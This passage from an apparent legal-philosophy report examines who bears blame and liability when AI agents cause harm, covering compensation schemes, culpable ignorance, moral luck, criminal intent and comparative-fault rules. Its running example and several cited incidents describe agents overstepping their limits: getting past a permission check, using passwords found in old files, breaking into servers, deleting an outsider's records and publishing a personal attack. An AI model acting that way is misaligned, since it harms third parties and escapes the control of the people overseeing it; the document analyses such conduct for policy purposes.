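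The United States goes further for vaccines. After lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. An injured person files a claim against the government in a special court procedure and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists known injuries and the period in which each should appear. If the injury matches the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. The program has paid out more than $5 billion.

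An equivalent of the vaccine injury compensation scheme for agents would need a levy, perhaps $1 per task, and a table of accidents that qualify. One entry could be "The agent changed a system that its user had no authority over", with the agent's logs as proof. The other entries would be hard to write because nobody has a list of the harms agents can cause, whereas doctors know roughly what a vaccine can do to a patient.

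A flat levy would also weaken the incentive to take care. Of the five developers described earlier, four have the permission check and cause $1 million of harm each, while the fifth lacks it and causes $2 million. A levy that covers all $6 million costs each developer $1.2 million. If the fifth developer installed the check, its levy would fall to $1 million, but it would have to pay $0.5 million for the check. It therefore saves $0.3 million a year by not installing it. To preserve the incentive, the levy would have to rise with each developer's own record of accidents, as premiums for workers' compensation do.

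The nearest model for disasters is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. Each plant must carry private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors contribute to a pool, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up the defence that they weren't at fault. In return, the Act caps their liability at the size of the pool, and Congress decides how to handle any losses above that.

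An AI version would need to require every company running a frontier model to join the pool, which amounts to a licence. It would also need an agreed definition of an AI accident and enough members to share the cost. The operators of more than 90 reactors back the nuclear pool. If six large AI developers each pledged $2 billion, the total would be $12 billion, less than a quarter of what the payment network disaster would cost. Taxpayers or victims would bear the rest, so the cap would in effect subsidise the riskiest part of the business.

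Unlike ordinary insurance, pooling gives each member a direct interest in the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. AI developers in a shared pool would have a similar reason to inspect one another, though they would have to let competitors look at their most valuable models.

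## Culpable and excusable failure

A compensation fund can pay the company that lost its records without anyone deciding who was at fault. The company's owners may still want to know whether anyone did something wrong, and a prosecutor will too if the case is serious enough.

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, a gym employee who presses a button on the wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't seem blameworthy, unless he should have known better. Philosophers disagree about how much he must have foreseen to deserve blame. Some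 think he must have realised that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough if he realised that somebody might get hurt. Lawyers have much the same disagreement about how broadly to describe a foreseeable harm.

John's mistake about the switch is an excuse, which means he did something wrong but doesn't deserve blame for it. A justification shows that the act wasn't wrong. John would have a justification if he had started the treadmill to knock Mary out of the path of a bullet.

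A developer whose agent has destroyed a stranger's records can offer an excuse ("we couldn't have known") or a justification ("we knew it might happen, but the risk was worth taking"). The developer can't easily offer both for the same danger, since that would mean claiming to have known about it while also claiming that nobody there could have known.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will cause some harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four steps:

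1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it does.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible when the machine does harm that they could neither predict nor prevent.
4. Society can't realistically give up such machines, so these cases will keep happening.

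One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, so Matthias concludes that the manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented the delay.

The second step applies less to today's agents than to this lift. Most agents run on a model that stops learning before release, so the developer can test the same model its customers will use. The developer still can't predict everything the agent will do, but it can limit the harm from unpredicted failures, as it does with the permission check.

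The third step has a bigger problem, which is that people can deserve blame for harm they couldn't prevent at the time if their earlier choice led to it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. Nobody at the developer controlled the agent when it deleted the records, but people there chose to build it, release it and stop testing it when they did. Matthias accepts part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

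In another footnote he argues that statistics can't settle who is responsible for an error, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. That is correct if responsibility requires someone to have chosen the particular error. But the developer in the example chose to release an agent with a known error rate, and people can reasonably judge that choice.

If every earlier choice was reasonable, we can't use tracing to blame anyone, and the gap remains. Blameless accidents happened before AI agents, though agents may make them more common. Matthias describes a NASA technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and says that society shares such losses through taxes and insurance without holding anyone responsible. Matthias also makes the gap look more alarming than it is by mostly treating moral responsibility and legal liability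 together. Under strict liability, a victim can collect compensation from a developer whom nobody blames.

Tracing responsibility can also fail inside a large company. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. The tester may have trusted the threat model, the manager may have trusted the tester, and the executive may have trusted the manager. A company can reduce the problem by requiring one named person's approval for each release, if that person has time to review it and the authority to refuse.

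A developer that can't make an agent safe with wide access can sell it with narrow access, so the fourth step is wrong to treat the choice as all or nothing. And if a dangerous agent were indispensable, its makers would have a justification for taking the risk, but that wouldn't mean they had no control over the risk.

### Blame for not knowing

Tracing often leads back to a moment when someone could have learned about the danger and didn't. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. John's might be throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Talbert (2013) adapts another example from Smith, in which a doctor gives a patient the wrong treatment but sincerely believes it is the best one. Whether she deserves blame depends partly on whether she is to blame for the mistaken belief.

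Suppose a developer skips a $50,000 test that would have shown that its agent uses any password it finds, and its staff release the agent believing it is safe. *Culpable Ignorance* (Smith, 1983) compares three views of such cases. On all three, the developer is to blame for skipping the test. On the Conservative view, its ignorance does not excuse the harmful release. On the Moderate view, the ignorance is a partial excuse. On the Liberal view, it is a full excuse, so the developer is to blame only for skipping the test.

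Smith concluded in 1983 that the Conservative and Moderate views work only if luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. She now thinks that even this assumption doesn't fully support them and that no good argument for them is available. If she is right, a developer that skips the test deserves the same blame whether or not its agent destroys anything.

In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Gideon Rosen argues that someone who acts from ignorance is culpable only if they are culpable for the ignorance, whether they are ignorant of facts or of right and wrong. His earlier notes, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), describe a walker called Ed who strays onto private land. Ed is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and somehow missed them, even though he could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office beforehand.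 Morality requires ordinary prudence from him, and checking land records before a walk would be maximal prudence. By the same standard, a developer can have a good excuse without having run every conceivable test.

Rosen's principle leads to scepticism about blame when he applies it repeatedly. The engineer who skipped the $50,000 test may have believed that an earlier test already covered the danger. She is then to blame for skipping it only if she is to blame for that belief, perhaps because she never read the earlier test's report. But she may not have realised that she needed to read it. The chain ends only when somebody does something while fully aware that it is wrong, all things considered. Rosen and others who argue this way think such moments are rare or very hard to identify, so most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be unwarranted. On this view, nobody would deserve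 blame for a disaster caused by years of corner-cutting if everyone at the company sincerely thought it was safe.

Most philosophers think the argument must go wrong somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes William FitzPatrick's reply that people are to blame for their ignorance, even if they didn't know they were doing wrong, if they could reasonably have been expected to find out and failed to through a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or lack of curiosity. Neil Levy objects that overconfident people see no reason to check, so it is unreasonable to expect them to.

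Alexander Guerrero's reply fits AI developers better. He argues that somebody who is unsure whether an act is permissible can deserve blame for going ahead, even if the uncertainty is nobody's fault. Unlike John, who had no idea that he was missing anything when he pressed the button, a company that releases an agent after reading that tests can't find every failure knows that it is missing something. To be excused, it has to show that releasing the agent was reasonable despite what it didn't know.

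Rosen calls the duty to inform oneself a "procedural epistemic obligation". A safety process is largely a way of meeting that duty, so its quality affects whether the developer has an excuse.

### Four versions of the server accident

The same $1 million accident could follow from very different conduct.

In one version, the developer tested the agent thoroughly, installed the permission check and monitored the agent after release. The agent got past the check through a flaw that no researcher had discovered in widely used login software. The developer has a good excuse because it met its duty to look for flaws, and no reasonable further search would have found this one.

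In another version, a tester recorded before release that the agent had twice used passwords it found in old files. To keep the launch date, a manager closed the report without reading it. The manager deserves blame, and the tester probably doesn't. The case would be harder if the manager had read the report, asked an expert and wrongly concluded that the passwords were harmless. A large company may also log thousands of warnings a week and miss a few even with a sensible system for sorting them. A warning on file proves that the company had the information, but whether the manager is to blame depends on what happened to the warning next.

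The developer in the third version had a process that was impressive only on paper. Staff copied the threat model from an older product and ticked the boxes for tests that nobody ran. Nobody knew about the passwords because nobody looked, and this ignorance is no excuse if a genuine process would have found the danger. If a genuine process would have missed it too, the company would escape a negligence claim, because its carelessness didn't cause the loss. Its managers would still deserve blame for the sham, which exposed strangers to every danger that real tests would have caught and misled anyone who relied on the documents.

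In the last version, the developer installed the check, estimated that one accident per million tasks would still happen, and published the estimate. One then did. The developer can't claim ignorance, so it needs a justification. It might argue that the agent's benefits far exceed $1 per task and that no affordable precaution would reduce the risk further.

| Version | If blame requires knowing that one is doing wrong | If failing to find out can be enough |
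|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw after a sound process | Nobody | Nobody |
| Warning ignored | The manager, only if aware that closing the report was wrong | The manager |
| Process only on paper | Anyone who knew the tests were fake and that faking them was wrong | Also managers who should have noticed |
| Known risk, disclosed and accepted | Nobody, if they sincerely thought the risk acceptable | Depends on whether the risk was justified |

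People will probably disagree most about the accepted risk. Some will see a good decision followed by bad luck, while others will object, as they do to the Hand formula, to weighing a stranger's property against other people's benefits. Publishing the estimate lets customers decide whether to accept the risk and experts challenge the figure, but it gives the company that lost its records no say. The developer has a much better answer for that company if it also promised to pay for any damage.

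### Same care, different luck

Imagine two developers that sell identical agents with the permission check and take identical care. Each developer's agent causes an average of one accident a year. In almost half of all years, one developer will have at least one accident and the other will have none. The unlucky developer will face angry victims and perhaps reporters, though it did nothing differently.

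Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this kind of problem moral luck in two 1976 papers. In Nagel's example, which is much like Cardi's drunk friends, two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement and only one hits a pedestrian. Most people blame that driver more, yet most also believe that nobody deserves extra blame for something outside their control, such as whether a pedestrian was there.

One response is that the drivers deserve equal blame and people's reactions are mistaken. Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments give this some support, since the outcome affected judgments less when the same people judged both endings. On this view, two developers that ignore the same warning are equally to blame even if only one of their agents does damage. Tort law doesn't treat them equally, because only one has a victim who can sue. A regulator that fines companies for skipping required tests comes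 closer to treating them equally.

A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander won't, which Williams called agent-regret. Rosen agrees that the driver may be right to feel terrible, but says that nobody should hold the accident against him and that the victim is morally obliged to forgive him. That is a lot to ask of an injured person, but it is easier to accept if forgiveness means giving up resentment and not a claim for compensation.

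The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988) that people can bear what he called "outcome responsibility" for harm without being to blame for it. He compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit for good results that depended partly on luck, so they should also accept responsibility for bad ones. Honoré thought this was fair because people who are capable of choosing sensibly gain more from it than they lose over time. A legal duty to pay requires a further reason, such as fault or an unusually risky activity.

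The developer in the example fits this account well. It collects fees for the 999,999 tasks that go right, including those that go right by luck, so it has a reason to make up for the one that goes wrong. It can owe the company an apology, an explanation, help with recovering the records and perhaps the full $1 million without deserving any blame for the accident. It would deserve blame, though, if it did nothing afterward.

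Honoré's argument doesn't settle who should pay in every case. A company that kept no backups also took a gamble and is responsible for the result, although it risked only its own records, while the developer risked other people's.

### What makes a failure criminal

A criminal conviction condemns the defendant, so criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, ranks four of them:

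- **Purpose:** the defendant wanted the result. An employee tells the agent to destroy a rival's records.
- **Knowledge:** the defendant was practically certain of it. An employee gives the agent a task that plainly can't succeed without destroying them.
- **Recklessness:** the defendant consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager reads that the agent keeps breaking into other companies' servers and releases it anyway.
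- **Negligence:** the defendant should have been aware of such a risk. The manager never asked what the agent did with passwords.

Criminal negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care, much worse than the carelessness that makes a company liable in tort, and many crimes require more than negligence. "Intent" usually means purpose, and sometimes also knowledge.

Someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact can't always escape liability by saying they didn't know it. Under the Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed the fact was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspects the agent is breaking into servers and orders staff to turn off its logs could meet this test, but a manager who lets the safety process deteriorate out of laziness probably wouldn't.

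Of the four versions of the accident, the one with the ignored warning is the most likely to involve a crime, but only if the manager understood the risk. In the version with the disclosed risk, the developer knew about the risk but wasn't reckless if taking it was justified.

An AI agent can create a gap in criminal liability. If a human technician deliberately broke into a stranger's server to finish a repair, prosecutors could charge the technician. If an agent did the same, they couldn't charge it, because it isn't a legal person. If the user asked only for a repair and the developer's staff wanted no break-in, neither had the intent that the main American hacking law requires. Companies can commit crimes, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1909, but usually only because someone working for them had the guilty state of mind. Gabriel Weil was describing this gap when he told Bloomberg,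 according to Stanciuc, that "no one could be liable under current law". That is a fair description of criminal law in such a case, but it is too broad if it includes civil law, since a careless developer could still owe damages.

Krook describes a more elaborate version, in which an agent pursuing a lawful goal hires people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. Each worker may see only an innocent errand. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would apply offences that require intent to those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. These rules would close the gap, but people with a good excuse could also be convicted. A courier who carries a parcel for an agent may know that agents sometimes misbehave and still have no reason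 to suspect this errand.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts keep the focus on human fault and use the agent's design as evidence of it. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for care. Safety features are the most useful of the three, because a missing permission check is good evidence of how careful the developer was, whereas an agent's persistence in finishing a repair gives little evidence of whether anyone wanted it to break into a server.

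### A proposal to drop the fault requirement

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed that whoever deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves, under both civil and criminal law. If a crime requires intent, the court would look for intent in the AI. The post argued that this would make companies reduce harm instead of building bureaucratic processes that "render them blameless".

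One commenter objected by comparing the AI to a dog that bites somebody. The commenter thought the owner should pay the medical bills, and perhaps more if the dog has bitten people before, but that it was "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as if he had bitten the victim on purpose. The author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter pointed out that this comparison doesn't help much, because prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by an ordinary employee.

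But prosecutors could charge the employee, who would probably also lose their job, and nothing equivalent happens to a model. Some commenters therefore suggested banning a model and its close relatives after a serious offence until the developer showed that it had made them safer. Others replied that a business could then lose a product it had built on the model because someone unconnected to the business had given the model a strange instruction.

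The dog-bite objection succeeds against the criminal version of the proposal, because it would convict the developer in the first server accident, who had done everything anyone could reasonably ask. The author expected most penalties to be fines that push companies to invest in safeguards, but larger civil damages could do the same without calling a careful company a criminal. People who run models on their own computers could face prison, and the author conceded that the law should be more lenient with them.

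Intent is also hard to establish in a machine. The author suggested checking whether the model's written reasoning showed that it realised it was hacking. A critic answered that an AI has no mental states, so a rule that depended on them would never make anyone liable. A court could avoid that argument by using the test in the civil bills in Rhode Island and New York, which is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime.

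### Whom people blame in practice

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when automated systems fail, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She called this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

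In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of safety drivers, but in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez may well have deserved some blame, but she was the only one convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

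An employee who has to approve 400 of an agent's actions an hour is in a similar position. The approval step prevents few accidents, but it ensures that a named person has approved each action that causes one.

Experimental results are less uniform than Elish's warning might suggest. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), which led to a 2020 journal article, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Machines scored about 76 out of 100 for blame in fully autonomous cars, and significantly less when they shared control with a human. Participants didn't think the machines were less competent, so perceived competence can't explain the difference. They also gave some blame to passengers in fully autonomous cars.

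Later studies disagree with one another. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites 2025 research in which people blamed self-driving systems more than they blamed humans, and other 2025 research that found little difference in healthcare. It also reports its own five experiments with British and American participants, based on a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts.

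Blame depended heavily on how much the AI decided for itself. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user's at 50 and the AI's at 74. In another experiment, an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack. Participants rated that human's blame at 94, so they blamed a person more than an AI for the same decision.

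One of the experiments, with 159 participants, added a developer. In one story, the developer's tests showed that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the two developers about equally harshly, which suggests that they didn't accept ignorance as an excuse when the developer could have found out. However, the user was malicious in the first story and innocent in the second, which could have affected the judgments. Neither story had a developer that tested carefully and found nothing, so the experiment can't show whether people would excuse one.

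Adding the developer also reduced the blame that participants gave the innocent user, but hardly changed their view of the AI. That is a problem for a court, which can't order an AI to pay. In an experiment with 199 American mock jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested what happens to the AI's share of the blame. Each juror read two of four stories, one of them about an AI system that deleted a business's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

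About 36% of the jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one story. In 73% of the judgments that blamed the AI, at least part of its share later went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of this was arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, 27% of these judgments still showed a shift towards the victim or user.

In a story about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each began by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's entire share to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties, roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. For a $1 million loss in a state that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, the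 third juror's change would cost the victim $150,000.

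## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

Since an AI can't pay compensation, courts have to divide the fault among its developer, deployer and user. A sensible division starts from what each could have done to prevent the harm.

The developer controls the model's training and built-in limits, such as the permission check. The deployer decides which systems and passwords the agent can use and who supervises it. The user chooses the task and how to word it. Herbosch argues that users should bear more responsibility the better able they are to make an informed choice. A network engineer who has read the agent's documentation would then be more responsible than a florist who accepted the default settings.

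A user's permission also has limits. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a March 2026 preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent had been logging in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. A federal court issued the injunction because Amazon had not agreed to the access. By June the case was on appeal.

Courts judge each party's care separately, so one party's sound process doesn't clear the others. A customer that hands the agent an administrator's password can still be at fault even if the developer ran 10,000 tests. The same is true of a developer that left out the permission check, however carefully the customer supervised the agent. A vendor also doesn't escape liability merely because its customer was using the tool. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of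 personnel software, on the theory that its AI screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

### Who pays when one party can't

Suppose the developer in the invented example left out the permission check. The customer gave the agent more access than the job needed and left an old password in its maintenance notes. A self-employed technician told the agent to restore the booking service by any means available, then went to lunch. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the customer and 10% to the technician. If the technician had been an employee, the customer would also owe the technician's 10%.

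Lawyers call this percentage division "comparative fault." The victim can also bear a share of the fault, as in the mock-juror experiment, but here the company was blameless. If everyone can pay, the developer owes $500,000, the customer $400,000 and the technician $100,000. The choice of rule matters when the customer is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the company never receives the customer's $400,000. Florida applies this rule to both negligence and product liability claims, according to the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025). A defendant there can also assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit if it proves that person was at fault. A developer therefore has good reason to blame a customer that is bankrupt or not part of the lawsuit.

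Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the whole $1 million from any liable defendant, and it would probably choose the developer. The developer would then have a right of contribution, which FindLaw explains as a right to recover money from defendants who paid too little. It could get $100,000 from the technician but nothing from the customer.

As a compromise, Connecticut lets a victim who has tried in good faith to collect a defendant's share ask the court to reallocate the unpaid part among the other defendants (Justia, *2023 Connecticut General Statutes*, 2023). The developer was five times as much at fault as the technician, so it would owe five sixths of the unpaid $400,000.

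| Rule, with the customer bankrupt | Developer pays | Technician pays | Company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Reallocation | $833,333 | $166,667 | Nothing |

The American Law Institute's volume on apportioning liability (2000) also lists two hybrid approaches. Some states impose joint liability only on defendants above a certain share of the fault. Pennsylvania generally sets the threshold at 60%, so the developer would owe $500,000 there. In other states, joint liability depends on the type of damages or case. Hawaii has mostly abolished it but keeps it for product liability, according to a chart by the law firm White and Williams. The company could therefore collect $1 million from the developer there by proving that the agent was defective, but perhaps only $500,000 by proving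 that the developer was careless.

Joint liability seems the fairer rule for a developer with a large share of the fault. The usual objection, made in testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2011), is that a defendant 1% at fault may have to pay for everything if the others are insolvent. The rule would also be hard on the technician if the developer went bankrupt. But if the solvent defendants don't cover the missing share, the loss falls on a victim who was 0% at fault. The percentages also measure blame rather than causation. If the permission check would have stopped the accident, the developer's omission was a cause of the entire $1 million loss, not just half of it.

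Under any of these rules, a developer that took reasonable care is not liable unless the agent was defective or the law imposes strict liability. Suppose the developer had installed the check, the agent had got past it, and the court had assigned 80% of the fault to the bankrupt customer and 20% to the technician. The company would recover $200,000 under several liability, while under joint liability it could demand $1 million from the technician, who probably couldn't pay it.

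### When a contract shifts the liability

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability. A developer's terms of service might require the customer to reimburse the developer for any claim arising from the use of the agent, including claims based on the developer's own negligence. American courts usually enforce an indemnity for the developer's negligence only if the clause explicitly covers it.

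The company that lost its records didn't sign this contract, so it can still sue the developer. Such agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit in an analysis that PYMNTS summarises. If the customer is solvent, the developer pays its $500,000 and claims it back under the indemnity, leaving the customer to pay $900,000. If the customer is bankrupt, the developer pays whatever it would have paid without the indemnity. A developer that relies on indemnities should therefore check that its customers are insured. In the opposite case, where the developer can't pay, the AI LEAD Act makes deployers liable.

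Indemnities can also weaken the developer's incentive to make the agent safer. The permission check costs the developer $0.5 million a year and prevents $1 million of harm, but a developer whose customers reimburse every claim saves money by leaving it out. Well-informed customers would refuse the clause or demand a lower price, but most customers can't measure how often the agent fails. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a briefing from a European think tank, also notes that deployers often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power.

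### Tesla and the distracted driver

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Autopilot case mentioned earlier, a jury divided fault between the manufacturer and the driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

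In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). DW reported total compensatory damages of $129 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla's share of that was about $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million went to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee had already settled with both.

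Because Florida uses several liability, the plaintiffs couldn't collect McGee's share of the damages, about $86 million, from Tesla. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, and McGee's share of the fault didn't reduce that amount. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, nearly twice the jury's valuation of the plaintiffs' losses, although it bore a third of the responsibility.

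The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The location limit is much like the permission check, since it would keep the system from operating where its maker didn't intend it to.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. Four business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the extra features weren't yet industry custom. The Florida attorney general's office has also sided with Tesla, according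 to Electrek.

The causation argument is stronger. If McGee's foot on the accelerator would have overridden all three features, their absence didn't cause the crash. The argument from custom is weaker, for the reason Judge Hand gave about radios on tugboats, although Florida judges a design by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made it. If the verdict stands, AI developers will find it harder to argue that a customer's recklessness relieves them of liability, particularly when a built-in limit could have contained that recklessness.

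### Using the agent's log to divide the fault

The jury in *Benavides* could picture what a driver and a car each do. With an agent it is harder to say where the user's decisions stop and the agent's begin. *Acting with AI* tries to find that point by borrowing from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analysed how people carry out plans together. It doesn't claim that an AI really shares anyone's intentions, only that people delegate to agents as if it did. It distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

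- In pure tool use, the human controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies.
- In joint planning, either the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the human acts on it.
- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the human's goal with another, or takes a step that has no logical connection to it.

A court would classify the step that caused the harm, using the agent's log of instructions, tool calls and approvals. It would look for a human goal, a chain of reasoning from that goal to the harmful step, and permission for the step. It would also check whether the agent asked for confirmation before taking a risky action, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders.

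In the server accident, the technician's goal was to restore the booking service, and the agent deleted the records to free up space for the repair. The deletion was unauthorised, but it served the goal, so the case counts as joint planning. The framework compares the technician to a client who gives an independent contractor a goal and lets the contractor choose the method. Such a client usually isn't liable for the contractor's mistakes. The developer or deployer would be liable for letting the agent delete an outsider's data without asking anyone.

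Comparing an AI agent to a human contractor explains why the user may not be liable better than it explains why the developer should be. Unlike a human contractor, an AI agent can't be sued. The maker of a contractor's tools normally isn't liable unless the tools were defective or the maker was careless, so a court would still have to find a defect or carelessness to hold the developer liable. Clients can also be liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent contractor, which is a useful precedent for cases where a deployer adopts an agent without looking into its record.

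The framework treats drift like what lawyers call a frolic, such as a delivery driver abandoning the route for a trip of their own. An employer generally isn't liable for an employee's frolic. Similarly, if an agent goes on a frolic, the user owes nothing and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. This may excuse deployers too readily, because drift could count as a characteristic risk of the deployer's operations, like the drunken sailor's damage to the drydock.

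### The framework's four cases

The man whose agent agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship in Davos had authorised the goal but not the expense, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* would hold the developer, the tool provider or the deployer responsible if the agent had no spending cap and didn't have to ask before committing his money. He would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make payments.

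In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Because the lawyers acted on ChatGPT's output, the division of responsibility depends on how the software presented it. The developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the interface made invented cases look like real search results, but the lawyers bear most of the fault if it displayed a warning to check every citation and they didn't.

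A third case draws on the lawsuits against Character Technologies. A chatbot gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm, though none of the user's requests led to this. The framework treats this as drift and puts the liability on the developer.

In the last case, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and hadn't read the post. The instructions set up joint planning, but the attack itself was closer to drift. The operator's share of responsibility depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer may bear the main liability if its software let an agent publish damaging claims about a real person without any review.

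A proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers draws on these cases. An agent should ask before taking high-risk actions, show its sources and how certain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If logs are missing, the court may hold that against whoever controlled the logging.

Judges could apply much of this without understanding machine learning, since they can check whether a confirmation step exists, but that step may not work. The paper acknowledges that users may get into the habit of approving everything, like the employee who approves 400 actions an hour. The standard may also demand more than reasonable care. Under the Hand formula, human approval of every outside action wasn't worth its cost, so a court would probably require confirmation only for the riskiest ones.

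### Autonomy levels

Interface proposes a simpler approach, based on British law for self-driving cars. A 2024 act protects the person inside from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. Under an earlier act, an insurer compensates the victim quickly and then seeks the money from whoever was responsible.

The briefing sorts agents into five levels. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move towards the developer. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developer bears most of the liability. The briefing is inconsistent about level 3, since elsewhere it describes users as still in charge at that level.

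Autonomy levels would give developers a reason to build approval steps and emergency stops, because they would face less liability for an agent that people can control. But a level describes an agent in general, while the log shows what happened in a particular accident. The scheme also covers only the developer and the user, with no separate role for the business that deploys the agent. Interface acknowledges that regulators must authorise a self-driving car before it goes on British roads, whereas nobody authorises agents, so users have to take more care in choosing one.

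### A careless deployer and an open-weight model

Suppose a customer buys a well-designed agent, gives it an administrator's password for the whole network and switches off the approval step. Applying the five levels mechanically would reward the customer for this, because turning a level 3 agent into something like level 5 moves liability from the customer to the developer. Interface warns against excusing users for careless deployment, but the levels don't determine how much the customer should pay.

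*Acting with AI* handles this case better because it takes into account who chose the autonomy. If the customer knowingly relaxes control, that decision is logged and increases the customer's share of the fault. The developer can still be liable if a single click removed every safeguard without a specific warning. If the software explained the danger and the customer went ahead, the customer should bear most, perhaps all, of the $1 million.

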